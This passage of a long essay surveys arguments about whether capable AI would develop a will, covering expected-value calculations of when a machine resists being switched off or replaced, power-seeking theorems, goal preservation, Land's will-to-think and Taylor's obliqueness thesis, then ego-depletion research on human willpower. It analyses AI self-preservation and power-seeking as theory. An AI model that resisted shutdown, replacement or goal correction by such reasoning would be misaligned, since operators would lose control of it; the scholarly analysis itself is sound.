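Now suppose the operators plan to replace the machine with a newer model that has the same task and would succeed with probability 0.88. Being switched off is now worth 0.88 and staying on is still worth 0.85, so the machine lets them replace it. It is slightly better at the task than its replacement, but the difference of 0.02 is less than the 0.05 it would lose by resisting. In general, the machine resists only when being switched off would reduce the chance of success by more than it would lose by resisting.

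If the newer model has a *different* task, the probability that the original task succeeds drops back to 0.1, and the machine resists again. Bostrom therefore considers keeping the same final goal, which he calls goal-content integrity, more fundamental than survival. Software can copy itself or move to another computer, so it may have little reason to preserve any particular body, but something must continue to pursue the goal.

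Pagel is therefore right that a computer doesn't mind being off, but it can still have a reason to stay on. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* argues that this reasoning treats AI too much like an evolved organism, but the calculation involves no biology. The article's better point is that properly designed systems have conditional goals under outside control. If a machine's goal were to do its task only while its operators wanted it to, preventing a switch-off would not help it succeed. But someone would have to build a machine that really had that goal, and Bostrom's thesis doesn't guarantee that this is easy.

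A different objection to Omohundro's example is that a chess program has no information about its off switch. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) points out that the program's goal has meaning only within the moves and positions its designers gave it to search. A faster program examines more positions, but none of them includes anything about its power supply. The objection is good if the robot contains an ordinary chess program, and it shows that processing power alone doesn't lead to self-protection.

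This objection is much weaker against an agent that can send commands to the computer it runs on and read its operators' emails. Such an agent already has ways to stay on, and more computation might help it find them. Bostrom expects a more intelligent agent to be more likely to recognise such steps. So a machine could begin to protect itself after an upgrade even if its goals had not changed.

Bostrom's list of useful intermediate aims also includes better reasoning, better technology and more resources, including computation, which a machine could use to run faster or for longer. Having a goal therefore gives a machine a reason to get more processing power, the reverse of the usual fear that processing power will produce a will. There are exceptions, such as Bostrom's example of the sea squirt larva, which swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for good, and then digests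 part of its own brain.

### How many goals favour staying on?

Self-preservation can't follow from every goal, since a machine whose only goal is to be off would switch itself off. Turner and colleagues found a way to count such goals to see whether they are the exception.

A hypothetical machine can settle permanently in one of three states: off, in the library or in the workshop. The rewards for these states are 1, 2 and 3, in some order. If the machine maximizes its long-run average reward, it settles in the state with a reward of 3. That state is "off" in only two of the six possible assignments of rewards, so the machine avoids being off in the other four. With 99 rooms and 100 different rewards, "off" would have the highest reward in only one of every 100 assignments.

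Their theorems generalise this. Suppose that one choice leads to a set of long-run possibilities, and another leads to a set that contains a copy of the first with its states relabelled. We take any reward function and reshuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way. Under some further conditions on how the two sets connect, the second choice is optimal for at least as many of the resulting reward functions as the first.

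The proof takes any assignment of rewards that favours the smaller set of possibilities and swaps the rewards between those states and their copies in the larger set. The new assignment favours the larger set. Each assignment that favours the smaller set has its own counterpart that favours the larger one, so at least as many assignments favour the larger set as the smaller one.

Turner and colleagues also define power, as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

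*POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [best V from s − R(s)]*

The average is over many possible reward functions. Subtracting *R(s)* removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, "off" has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. Now suppose the agent can stay in a state or move permanently to one other. In a version where it must wait a step, the state's power approaches 2/3 as the agent becomes more patient. In Turner and colleagues' two-state example, the power is exactly 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

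The shutdown result applies to the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game enters a "game over" state and stays there, while a living player can reach thousands of other lasting patterns of play. For most reward functions, the best policy therefore avoids dying immediately, even though most of these functions look nothing like the game's real score.

All this depends on strong assumptions: the world has a finite number of states, the agent can observe them fully, its policy is optimal, and "off" is a single state with no way out. The shutdown result also assumes that the agent maximises average reward over an unlimited future. Each reshuffling of the rewards counts equally, although engineers try to choose good rewards rather than picking them at random.

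Turner and colleagues say they have not proved that a superintelligent machine would seek power. They only conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at others' expense. On his website, TurnTrout, Turner has since called the focus on optimal policies a misleading way to think about AI alignment. He prefers his later paper with Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, which covers decision-makers ranging from optimal to random, including some that learn from experience. Its argument depends on whether adjusting a decision-maker can redirect it from one target to another.

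### Counting goals and predicting machines

The counting depends heavily on how we divide the world into states. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) replaces the single "off" state with a large network of states that he calls Dreamland, which an agent can enter but never leave. Inside, it can move about and do harmless things such as count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that going there is usually the best choice. In the building with a library and a workshop, dividing "off" into ten kinds of sleep would give sleep the highest reward in ten cases out of 12.

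Defenders of the theorem could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then engineers could make machines safe by offering them plenty of ways to sleep. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would see that all the kinds of sleep are much the same and value them similarly. Thorstad sympathises with this reply, but accepting it means no longer treating every reshuffling of rewards as equally relevant. The calculation with 0.9 and 0.1 is less vulnerable to this objection because it doesn't count states and depends only on whether staying on makes success more likely.

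Thorstad also doubts that reshuffling an agent's goals tells us much about the actual agent. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. He didn't get his values at random from his upbringing, and machines don't get theirs at random from training. He is right that counting possible goals doesn't tell us how likely training is to produce them.

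A separate worry is that people will give a machine a badly specified goal, such as curing cancer as quickly as possible, and it will pursue that goal regardless of the harm. In reply, Thorstad describes asking GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognise a terrible plan, but its answer in a conversation is weak evidence of what a far more capable agent would do over months of work.

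### Useful is not the same as worth pursuing

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow distinguishes two claims that people often confuse, that power, money and technology would be useful to an agent with almost any goal, and that such an agent would pursue them. Gallow's own goals would be easier to achieve if he were a billionaire, but he isn't trying to become one because it would take too much time and would probably fail. Thorstad adds that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also cares about other people and the law. To predict whether a machine will pursue power, we need to know how much time and effort that would take, what the risks are, and what else the machine cares about.

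One reply is that these costs would be small for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the costs are small is already assuming something about its desires. This is partly right. Intelligence doesn't make breaking a promise matter less to an agent that cares about keeping its promises, but it does reduce the time and risk of failure in many tasks, whatever the agent wants.

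Gallow then tests the second claim. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and grants, for the sake of argument, that her desires are random. Each way the world could turn out, *W*, gets a desirability *D(W)* drawn independently of the others. Sia chooses the act *A* with the highest expected utility, which is the planner's formula for a single decision:

*EU(A) = Σ D(W) · P_A(W)*

*P_A(W)* is the probability of *W* if she does *A*. Gallow proves that, given any two acts in a one-off decision, she is as likely to prefer the first as the second, even if one is seizing a power station and the other is gardening. But he finds three biases when there are more options or a series of decisions.

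**Sia leans towards acts that leave less to chance.** The value of a gamble is an average over many outcomes, some good and some bad to her, whereas a sure outcome can be extremely good or extremely bad. Her best option is therefore more likely to be one with a sure outcome. The effect can be small. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, she picks the most certain one about 38 percent of the time and the least certain one about 29 percent.

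An agent leans towards keeping her desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them so that she will choose *a*. Keeping them gets her the better of two outcomes, rather than just one. If the values of all three outcomes are drawn from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times out of three.

**She tends to choose acts that leave her more choices later.** Suppose she can take today's prize or wait for one of nine others, which come one a day over the next nine days. Today's prize is the best of the ten only one time in ten, so she usually waits.

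A preference for having more choices later can lead an agent to risk its survival. Gallow imagines that Sia can stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which has a one-in-six chance of killing her but offers the same choice again if she lives. Other things being equal, if she sticks to plans she makes at the start, she is much more likely to play than to stay safe, because playing leads to more possible futures. He also doubts that killing off humanity would leave her with more choices, since other people's decisions keep presenting us with new ones. Replying to critics, Gallow says that two of the biases have opposite effects on plans for gaining power. There are more such plans, but their results are less predictable, and he doesn't know which effect is stronger.

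He concludes that instrumental convergence contains "some grains of truth" but is "mostly false", and that it doesn't make catastrophe the default outcome. This goes too far, because his conclusion depends heavily on Sia's desires being independent of one another. Real goals have a structure. A machine that wants paperclips prefers a world with a million of them to a world with a thousand, and values most of the worlds in between accordingly. Steel and electricity are useful for reaching any of these worlds. Random desires have no such pattern, so we should expect less convergence from them than from the goals people actually try to give machines.

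Structure can also work against convergence. Gallow notes that if Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, building up resources would only keep you waiting. By contrast, Bostrom describes a machine that wants exactly 32 paperclips. It could finish them and then keep acquiring resources to check its work repeatedly, as long as checking had no downside for it. The two machines differ because delay works against the goal of bringing milk quickly. Both goals are modest, so giving a machine a modest goal is not enough to limit what it does.

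*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more cautious. It finds some truth in the claim that they will, but concludes that the claim may not help much with prediction, because we often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power until we know its goals. A ship is more useful than a printing press to someone who wants to travel, but not to someone who wants to publish. The claim is more helpful for predicting what agents will do if they have a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, since someone who can do anything can both travel and publish. The argument is therefore weakest for ordinary systems with limited options and stronger for the kind that people fear most.

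### A will that serves a given goal

If we give an aim to a capable planner that understands its own situation, it may keep itself running, protect its aim from change and collect what it needs, as long as the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. This is a good part of what people mean by willpower. Omohundro calls such tendencies drives, but Bostrom dislikes the word because it suggests an urge that willpower sometimes resists. He points out that people file their tax returns, yet nobody says they have a drive to do so. The planner persists in the same way, without a struggle, and stops when a good enough replacement is available.

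The argument doesn't explain where the machine's goal came from. The goal, *R*, is an input, and a planner without one has no reason to protect itself or do anything else. The argument also doesn't show that the machine would choose its own goals. If anything, the machine has a reason not to, since changing its goal would make it less likely to achieve the one it has now.

Bostrom allows that an agent may sometimes change its final goals on purpose. It might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it, or drop part of a goal that takes up too much storage. It might also have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate, which resembles Frankfurt's second-order volitions. But in each case, the agent makes the change because of a goal it already has.

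People hold their final goals less rigidly. Bostrom mentions someone who doesn't much like children but decides to have one, expecting to love the child for its own sake once it arrives. People also look back on a 20-year career and decide it was never worth pursuing. The planner can't decide that about *R*, because *R* is its only standard for what is worth pursuing.

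## The argument that intelligence is itself a will

The philosopher Nick Land thinks that a very intelligent machine would not keep serving an instruction someone gave it when it was much less intelligent, because a mind that can reason about everything else will also reason about its goal. In his view, if such a mind pursues anything for its own sake, it pursues better thinking. Intelligence and will would then be one thing, and nobody could build the first without the second.

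### The will to think

Land made his case in posts on his blog, Outside in. Omohundro had treated drives such as self-preservation as means to other goals. Land says instead that these drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes", in a passage quoted in Malcolm Pollack's *Of Machines and Monkeys* (2017). As evidence, Land argues that nature has only ever produced final values by exaggerating useful ones. He considers intelligence the most useful means because it improves all the others, so he expects it to become the highest end.

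Land's best-known argument reworks a story about Gandhi that illustrates why an agent would protect its present goals. In the original, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses, because he opposes killing and can see what he would do after taking it. In Land's version, the pill makes Gandhi vastly more intelligent, but it may also change his values in ways that he could understand only after taking it. Land calls the desire to take this pill the will-to-think. He argues that if Gandhi refuses, he must trust some other guide more than he trusts intelligence. Land thinks nobody can defend that position consistently, since defending it requires thought.

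Land also holds that thinking is something a mind *does*, and that it happens only when something drives the mind to do it. A mind that improves its own thinking is acting on itself. We can put these ideas together as follows:

1. A mind thinks only if something drives it to think.
2. A highly intelligent mind works on itself and improves how it thinks.
3. So it has a drive to think better, and no other drive is strong enough to shut this one off.
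4. It examines its other goals too, and won't keep one merely because someone put it there.
5. Minds that let some other goal limit their thinking lose to minds that don't.
6. Therefore, the only lasting final goal of a highly intelligent mind is more intelligence.

Step 1 is true if "drives" just means "causes". A chess program searches through positions because its instructions make the processor do so, and it searches for longer when its user gives it more time. Neither of these causes is a desire to think. If "drives" means "makes it want to", step 1 assumes that thinking requires a will, which is what Land needs to prove.

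The move from step 3 to step 6 has a different problem. Suppose a woman studies law for ten years to get her brother out of prison. Her drive to study is strong enough that no other desire stops her, but she doesn't study for its own sake. A machine that wants paperclips could similarly spend a billion years making itself more intelligent and only then start on the paperclips. Some sympathetic readers of Land accept this, and take him to be making only the much weaker claim that no other goal may defeat the drive to think. That claim rules out a superintelligence whose goal made it stop thinking before it became intelligent, but Bostrom never said there could be one.

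The story of the pill leaves out several of Gandhi's options. He could look for a way to become more intelligent that is less likely to damage his values, or first try to work out what preserving them would involve. He could also think carefully and decline the pill without contradicting himself, because using intelligence doesn't commit him to seeking more of it. A defender might reply that the pill is only an illustration, and that people who think hard about their values do change them. Many do, but others decide to keep the values they had.

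Pollack finds Land's claim about nature plausible. If there is nothing beyond the natural world, he says, then love, loyalty and honour are adaptations that helped our ancestors pass on their genes. But this counts against Land's conclusion. Friendship may have begun as a way of staying alive, yet people sometimes die for their friends. It has become an end that can override self-preservation, so people have purposes beyond Omohundro's drives. Means seem to become ends quite often in nature, and this has produced many different ends.

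Land says that looking for purposes outside nature has no prospect of success, which Pollack also calls a statement of faith. Pollack thinks such purposes may exist, and would have to come from God. If none exist, he says, he is free to choose any goal, such as loving his neighbour. Nothing in Land's view of nature obliges him to choose intelligence instead.

Some of this disagreement comes from the word "intelligence". Bostrom uses it for a skill, while Land uses it for a process that uses its results to correct itself and creates improbable order around it. A brilliant planning program that nobody is running has intelligence in Bostrom's sense but not in Land's. If intelligence *means* a process that keeps itself going and keeps improving, then it includes something like a will by definition. But when engineers add processing power to a planner, they will increase its skill, and whether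 it will also start to sustain and improve itself is still an open question that the definition can't settle.

### What competition would favour

Some of Land's defenders now rely mainly on step 5. They claim that minds with narrow goals are unlikely to last where minds compete, so we shouldn't treat a superintelligent paperclip maker as the default. They accept that such a machine is logically possible, and they don't claim that intelligent minds will be kind to people.

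The distinction between the possible and the likely is a good one, and some people on the other side of the debate also neglect it. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises AI safety advocates for inferring that unfriendly AI is likely from the claim that it is theoretically possible. Land's defenders therefore have to show that competition is likely to favour a love of intelligence, not just that it could.

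The main argument for this view is that pursuing a narrow goal uses up computation. People know well enough what a paperclip is, but a machine that thinks in terms of particles and fields would have to translate between these and the human category, and it might have to revise the translation whenever its understanding of physics improved. A rival that wanted only more intelligence would avoid this work and could grow faster.

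One reply is that a machine could easily work out how to pursue a goal like making paperclips. If aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made, we would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. A machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same practical problem and could solve it in the same way. It wouldn't need to make any paperclips while competing with a rival. It could put everything into growth, as the rival does, and still keep paperclips as its goal.

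Even a small disadvantage might matter if the competition lasted long enough. Suppose the rival grows by 10 percent a year, while the paperclip machine uses 1 percent of its resources to maintain its goal and so grows by 9.9 percent. If they start out equal, the rival will be about 10 percent larger after 100 years, two and a half times as large after 1,000 years, and about 9,000 times as large after 10,000 years. But these figures hold only if the paperclip machine keeps using 1 percent of its resources this way as it grows. Knowing what a paperclip is probably takes about as much computation for a machine the size of a planet as for one the size of a room. If the amount of computation stays fixed, it becomes a tiny share of a growing machine's resources, and the rival's proportional lead soon stops increasing.

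Competition could also end early if one machine won and prevented any others from arising. Land's defenders reply that staying in control would be a permanent intellectual challenge, since the machine would have to watch for new threats, repair itself and keep its own copies loyal. That is probably true, but it only gives the machine a reason to *use* intelligence, and its goal could still be to make paperclips.

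A more serious difficulty is that competition doesn't always favour the most intelligent competitor, because thinking takes time and energy. Some critics imagine simple probes that spread through space with just enough intelligence to find energy and copy themselves. Defenders answer that thinking also brings in resources, as the success of human beings suggests, and that in a war between civilisations good strategy would matter more than having the most probes. Both sides could be right, because competition favours intelligence only while its benefits outweigh the time and energy it uses. Bostrom's example of the sea squirt, which digests part of its brain once it has found a rock, shows an animal that no longer needs as much intelligence. A machine that wanted more intelligence for its own sake would keep spending time and energy on it after it stopped being useful. In a close competition,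 that would be a handicap too, and perhaps a bigger one than having to remember a separate goal such as making paperclips.

For now, people do much of the selecting. Companies decide which models to train further and which to abandon, and they have commercial reasons to prefer models that do what customers ask. This selection might produce machines that want to please, or to look as if they have finished a task. It would favor a love of thinking only if that love helped the machines score well.

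The computer scientist Danny Hillis (2015) writes in *I Think, Therefore AI* that it is "in the nature of intelligence to grow", and that thinking machines will be hungry for both physical and computational power. He doesn't argue for this directly, but he compares such machines to governments and corporations. People designed these organisations to serve them, but the organisations developed goals of their own. He says that no intelligent chief executive believes their company efficiently serves its shareholders. Yet we still depend on such organisations for our food.

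The comparison is good evidence that the goals of a complicated system can drift from what its designers intended. It's weaker evidence that intelligence naturally tends to grow, because companies consist of people who were already ambitious, and companies usually expand to gain money or customers. Hillis doesn't go as far as Land. He wants designers to build human values into thinking machines, and calls this a hard problem that we must get right. Trying would be pointless if more intelligence always replaced those values with a love of intelligence.

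### When a mind's concepts change

Land's defenders also point to how human goals have changed. Evolution gave our ancestors an urge to explore the next valley, and their descendants map radiation from the early universe. An urge for status led to rockets and abstract mathematics. On this view, a powerful mind makes a simple goal broader and more abstract, so we shouldn't expect a machine that has mastered physics to pursue its original goal as rigidly as a bacterium swims towards sugar.

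Critics reply that people may build rockets out of an old desire for status. People have also kept their taste for sugar. Even if human goals did change as people came to understand more, they changed in many directions. People built monasteries, invented contraception and began to worry about the welfare of animals, and it would be hard to describe all of this as a search for greater intelligence.

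In *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), Jessica Taylor offers a better explanation of why learning might change goals. People and machines have to express a goal in terms of the things they believe exist. Suppose we tell a machine to protect fish, and it learns the word from sailors who count whales as fish. It later learns that whales are mammals. It could stop protecting whales, because they aren't fish, or continue, because they are among the animals it always meant to protect. Either choice is consistent with its original goal.

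One way to keep the old goal is to translate new descriptions of the world into old ones before judging them:

*U_new(s) = U_old(m(s))*

Here *s* is a situation described in the new terms, *m* translates it into the old terms, and *U_old* is the value the machine gave to situations before it learned anything new. If there is one correct translation, the machine can still want the same things however much it learns. Taylor has looked at proposed ways of finding such a translation and doubts that any is satisfactory, though she says a good one would change her mind.

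In easy cases, agents can protect a goal while they learn. People who find out that a tomato is botanically a fruit still leave it out of fruit salad. It's much harder when an agent stops believing in the thing its goal was about. A man who has spent his life trying to save his soul, and then stops believing in souls, can't preserve that goal by adjusting a definition. So learning will disrupt some goals but not others, and a machine that cared about keeping its goal would have a reason to revise its concepts carefully.

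Taylor uses this to argue for a position between Bostrom's and Land's. She accepts that the theory of ideal rationality leaves an agent's goals open, so two perfectly rational agents could want different things. She therefore rejects what she calls the diagonality thesis, which says that final goals converge on a single point as intelligence increases. (Land describes his own view as a diagonal, though she says he never states a thesis as specific as this one.)

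But she also rejects a strong version of orthogonality that she takes from Yudkowsky. According to this version, making an intelligent agent with a given goal is no harder than it has to be, given how hard it is to work out how to achieve the goal. Taylor interprets this in terms of the length of a computer program:

*length of agent ≈ length of intelligence + length of goal + a constant*

The lamp robot fits this formula well. Its programmer can make it prefer darkness by changing one line and leaving the planner alone. Taylor thinks goals and intelligence are harder to separate in more realistic minds, because values can reuse parts of the machinery for thinking, which makes some combinations of intelligence and goals more natural than others. She calls this view obliqueness, after a line that is neither parallel nor perpendicular to another.

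One of her arguments concerns consistency. Suppose a machine prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap it prefers. A trader can sell it one drink after another until it has its first drink again and is three pennies poorer. A more intelligent machine would probably notice and change its preferences, so greater intelligence does affect what a machine wants. But consistency mostly limits how its preferences fit together, not what they are for. The machine can settle on tea, coffee or cocoa as its favourite without losing any more money.

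Taylor also argues that we can't always separate an agent's values from its beliefs by watching what it does. For example, two people might each be deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The first thinks the chance of rain is 1/2. Getting soaked would cause her 6 points of discomfort, and carrying the umbrella causes 2 points in any weather. Her expected discomfort is 3 without the umbrella and 2 with it, so she takes it.

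The second person thinks the chance of rain is 2/3, but cares half as much about everything that happens on rainy days. For him, getting soaked costs 3 points, and carrying the umbrella costs 1 point in the rain and 2 points in dry weather. His expected cost is 2 without the umbrella and 4/3 with it. For both people, leaving the umbrella at home is one and a half times as bad as taking it. They would also agree about any other plan we scored the same way. In general, an agent chooses between acts by adding up *probability × value* over the ways the world could be. If we double the probability of some of these, halve the values there, and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1, the agent's choices stay the same.

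Since everyone agrees that thinking changes beliefs, Taylor takes this as a reason to doubt that values stay fixed. She considers it one of her weaker arguments, and it has a gap, because the two people may differ even if we can't tell them apart from their choices. We can also look inside a machine, and in the lamp robot we would find the reward written on its own line.

Taylor uses logical induction to model how a mind's values might change as it thinks, without all minds ending up with the same values. Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. Programs bet on the statements, and a theorem prover settles the bets when it can. The method can end up with very different probabilities for statements that can never be proved or disproved, but it keeps adjusting them to fit its other probabilities. More computation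 changes these probabilities without forcing them towards particular values. Taylor suspects that the goals of advanced minds behave similarly.

Her final worry is about machines whose designers *do* try to keep the goal separate. A designer might combine a simple rule for scoring outcomes with a very powerful search over possible programs. The search could then find a program that is a better agent than the original system, and that program might take control and pursue its own aims. This is probably the best support for Land's view that a simple goal can't govern a very intelligent mind forever. But the new program could have almost any goal, including making paperclips.

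Taylor's position seems more plausible than Land's for minds that learn. It gives us reason to expect a machine's goals to change as it becomes more intelligent, but not to expect them all to become a desire for intelligence.

### Loving thought or only using it

If Land's argument worked, it would show that every sufficiently intelligent machine *wants* to think better and keeps thinking whatever else people tell it to do. That would be only half of self-direction. The machine would give up the ends people had set for it, but it wouldn't choose its new end, because every other machine of its kind would arrive at the same one.

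Land's defenders predict that the most successful systems will spend more and more effort on improving their own intelligence. Bostrom would expect much the same from systems with ordinary goals, since greater intelligence helps with most goals. So if a machine designs a better version of itself, we can't tell from that alone whether it values intelligence for its own sake or only as a means to another goal.

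The two explanations make different predictions when more thinking no longer helps. Suppose a machine's job is to keep a greenhouse at 20 degrees, and it already does this almost perfectly. We offer it either a spare heater, in case the first one breaks, or a lot of extra computing power that would do nothing for the plants. It should take the heater if it uses intelligence only as a means, and the computing power if it has a will-to-think. If machines with very different jobs chose the computing power more often as they became more capable, that would be good evidence for Land, provided that their training had not rewarded them for acquiring it. If far more capable machines still chose the heater, that would be good evidence against him.

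Another experiment could test whether goals survive learning. Researchers could train many copies of a system to pursue different narrow goals, then teach all of them a great deal and see what they pursued afterwards. If the copies kept their original goals, that would support the strong version of orthogonality. If their goals changed in different directions, that would favor Taylor's view. Land's view requires all of them to end up wanting to be more intelligent.

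## Human willpower and mental capacity

Nobody has built the machines that Land and Taylor argue about, but psychologists have spent decades measuring willpower, the part of will involved in persisting, in people. They disagree about what it consists of. Their theories treat it as a store of energy, a calculation about what effort is worth, or a bargain between a person's present and future selves. Each theory implies a different answer to whether a mind with more processing power would also have more willpower.

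### Willpower as a store of energy

Baumeister, who doubts that computers can want anything, has the best-known theory of human willpower. In *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, he recalls noticing in 1980s research that self-control seemed to wear out with use. People who tried to diet and quit smoking at the same time did badly at both. Even navy personnel watching sonar screens for enemy submarines couldn't stay attentive indefinitely. Psychologists at the time often compared the mind to a computer, but he proposed that it runs on a limited supply of energy.

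Baumeister, Bratslavsky, Muraven and Tice tested whether willpower is a limited resource in *Ego Depletion: Is the Active Self a Limited Resource?* (1998). They sat hungry students in a room that smelled of fresh chocolate cookies. Some students could eat the cookies, while others had to eat radishes instead. Everyone then worked on geometric puzzles, not knowing they were unsolvable. The radish eaters gave up after about 8 minutes and the cookie eaters after about 19. Students who skipped the food stage lasted about 21 minutes.

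According to the strength model, resisting the cookies used up some of a resource that the students also needed for the puzzles. The researchers called the result ego depletion, in homage to Freud (Baumeister and Vohs, 2016). Hundreds of later experiments used the same two-task design. One group starts with a task that requires self-control and another with an easier one, then both do a second task that requires self-control.

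The resource in the strength model is separate from processing power, just as a phone's battery is separate from its processor. If the model is right, two people could be equally intelligent and differ greatly in willpower, or one person could have plenty of willpower in the morning and little at night.

### What happened when many laboratories tried it

Researchers usually report the size of the effect as *d*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. *Challenges to Ego-Depletion Research Go beyond the Replication Crisis* (Lurquin and Miyake, 2017) cites a 2010 analysis that pooled the published experiments and found *d* = 0.62. If scores follow a bell curve, this means a randomly chosen depleted person would do worse than a randomly chosen undepleted one about 67% of the time, compared with 50% if depletion made no difference.

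*A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues, 2016) tested whether using self-control on one task leaves people with less of it for the next. Published experiments can mislead because journals are more likely to print a positive result than a failure, so 23 laboratories agreed in advance on one procedure and ran it on 2,141 people. They found an effect of *d* = 0.04, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15. With an effect that size, a randomly chosen person who had first done a task requiring self-control would do worse than a randomly chosen person who had not about 51 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect.

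Baumeister and Vohs objected that few earlier studies had used this task. Discover's *The End of Ego Depletion Theory* pointed out that people can always find fault with a method afterwards, and doubted that Baumeister and Vohs would have objected if the result had been positive.

Vohs then led a replication that was much harder to dismiss in this way. For *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021) asked experts on depletion to propose tasks, and the participating laboratories picked those they thought most effective and practical. Thirty-six laboratories tested 3,531 people in two versions of the experiment.

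In 20 laboratories, people crossed out every letter "e" on a page. On the next page, some carried on as before, while others had to check for nearby vowels before crossing out each "e". Everyone then tried to trace three figures without lifting the pen or retracing a line, which was impossible for two of them. In the other 16 laboratories, people wrote about a recent trip for five minutes, some without using any word containing "a" or "n". They then estimated things such as the number of seeds in a watermelon.

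The overall effect was *d* = 0.06, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.14. The data were 4.4 times more likely under no effect than under an effect of around 0.30, the size the researchers had specified beforehand. On the tracing task, depleted people gave up about 27 seconds sooner, after an average of roughly 16 and a half minutes. The researchers had excluded nearly a third of the participants under rules they set in advance. With everyone included, the effect was 0.08 and statistically significant. Vohs and colleagues think the results could mean that there is no effect, that there is a small one, or that it is too early to tell. Englert and Bertrams (2021) argue in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion* that the study doesn't settle whether the effect exists.

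Baumeister makes two main replies. He says that the replications mostly failed to deplete people, so they never tested what depletion does. He also says that an editor made the 2021 team bury its positive result in a supplementary file, but this is overstated, since the article's abstract reports the 0.08. His first reply has some merit. Across both versions, the depleted groups reported feeling only slightly more tired than the others, and the people who felt most tired showed a larger effect. Difficulty alone wasn't enough to produce the effect, since people who had to avoid "a" and "n" found the task much harder than people who could write freely (*d* = 3.09), yet did no worse on the estimates (*d* = 0.01). Perhaps five minutes of awkward writing is hard without being tiring.

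*Revisiting Ego Depletion* (Dang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested this possibility with a much longer first task. People spent 30 to 40 minutes on an antisaccade task, in which they must look away from a flash that naturally draws the eye. They then did a second task, responding to some signals and holding back on others. Across 14 samples and 2,078 people, the effect size was between 0.31 and 0.35, which means that a randomly chosen person from the depleted group would do worse than one from the comparison group about 59 times in 100. The effect hardly varied from sample to sample.

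Baumeister considers the matter settled. *Self-control and limited willpower*, a 2024 review of ego depletion theory, had already called the effect's replicability "well established", which was premature after the results of 2016 and 2021. In *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, the psychologist Michael Inzlicht, whose laboratory took part in the 2021 study, accepts the new result but thinks it shows fatigue. Researchers have known for a century that people tire after long effort. The original theory was about a special resource that a few minutes of resisting cookies could deplete, and Inzlicht doesn't think a result from a 40-minute task vindicates the thousand or so studies that used brief ones. (He discloses that he has worked with Dang.) *Ego Does Not Deplete over Time*, another recent study, tested whether the effect grows the longer people work at a demanding task and found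 that it doesn't.

Baumeister and Inzlicht cite the same real-world evidence: doctors prescribe more unnecessary antibiotics as the day goes on, and medical workers clean their hands less often towards the end of a shift. Fatigue is clearly real, but the comparison with machines depends on whether tired people are unable to make an effort or unwilling to. Inzlicht says they become less willing. Baumeister's findings also suggest this, because he reports that depleted people perform well again when offered a good enough incentive, although they are even more tired afterwards. He and Vohs therefore revised the theory, and now propose that people conserve energy well before it runs out and release more of it for tasks that matter to them. The revised theory must also explain how the brain decides which tasks matter enough.

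Inzlicht and Schmeichel proposed in *What Is Ego Depletion?* that effort changes people's motivation. The 2021 study found no difference in how motivated the two groups said they were. This counts against the proposal, but not strongly, because the groups also barely differed in performance, leaving little for motivation to explain.

### What else the mind could be doing

Robert Kurzban, Angela Duckworth and colleagues (2013), in *An Opportunity Cost Model of Subjective Effort and Task Performance*, explain effort without assuming a store of energy. Some mental abilities, such as holding several things in mind or directing attention, can serve only one or two tasks at a time, so using them on one task means giving up others. The value of the best alternative given up is the task's opportunity cost. Kurzban and colleagues think people experience this opportunity cost as the unpleasant feeling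 of effort, and that the feeling pushes them to consider switching tasks.

Suppose a student is revising with her phone beside her. A minute of revision is worth 5 to her and a minute of reading messages is worth 3. She keeps revising, but it feels like work because she is giving up the messages. After an hour she has learned the easy material, so another minute of revision is worth only 2, and she reaches for the phone. If she had left it in another room, and her best alternative had been looking out of the window, worth 1, the same page would have felt easier and she would have carried on. She stops because the messages are now worth more to her than revision, not because she has used up a supply of willpower, though her behaviour would look the same either way.

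In this account, the student needs willpower because her processing capacity is limited. If her brain could revise and read messages at the same time without doing either worse, she would have nothing to resist.

The model has difficulty explaining why sonar operators' attention fails even when their lives may depend on it. A defender could reply that a submarine is very unlikely to appear in any one minute, so watching closely for that minute has little value. This explains the sonar operators' lapses, but not those of a driver who falls asleep at the wheel on a busy motorway. Bodies also have needs that no calculation about attention can override for long. The model is also too flexible, because unless someone measures the value of the alternatives in advance, we can explain any lapse by supposing that the alternative had become more attractive.

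### When effort is worth it

Amitai Shenhav, Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen (2013), in *The Expected Value of Control*, turn the idea into a formula. By control they mean overriding a habit in order to do a task, such as naming the green ink in which someone has printed the word "red". The brain can apply control to different tasks and at different strengths. For each option *c* in a situation *s*, the expected value of control is:

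*EVC(c, s) = Σ P(outcome | c, s) · Value(outcome) − Cost(c)*

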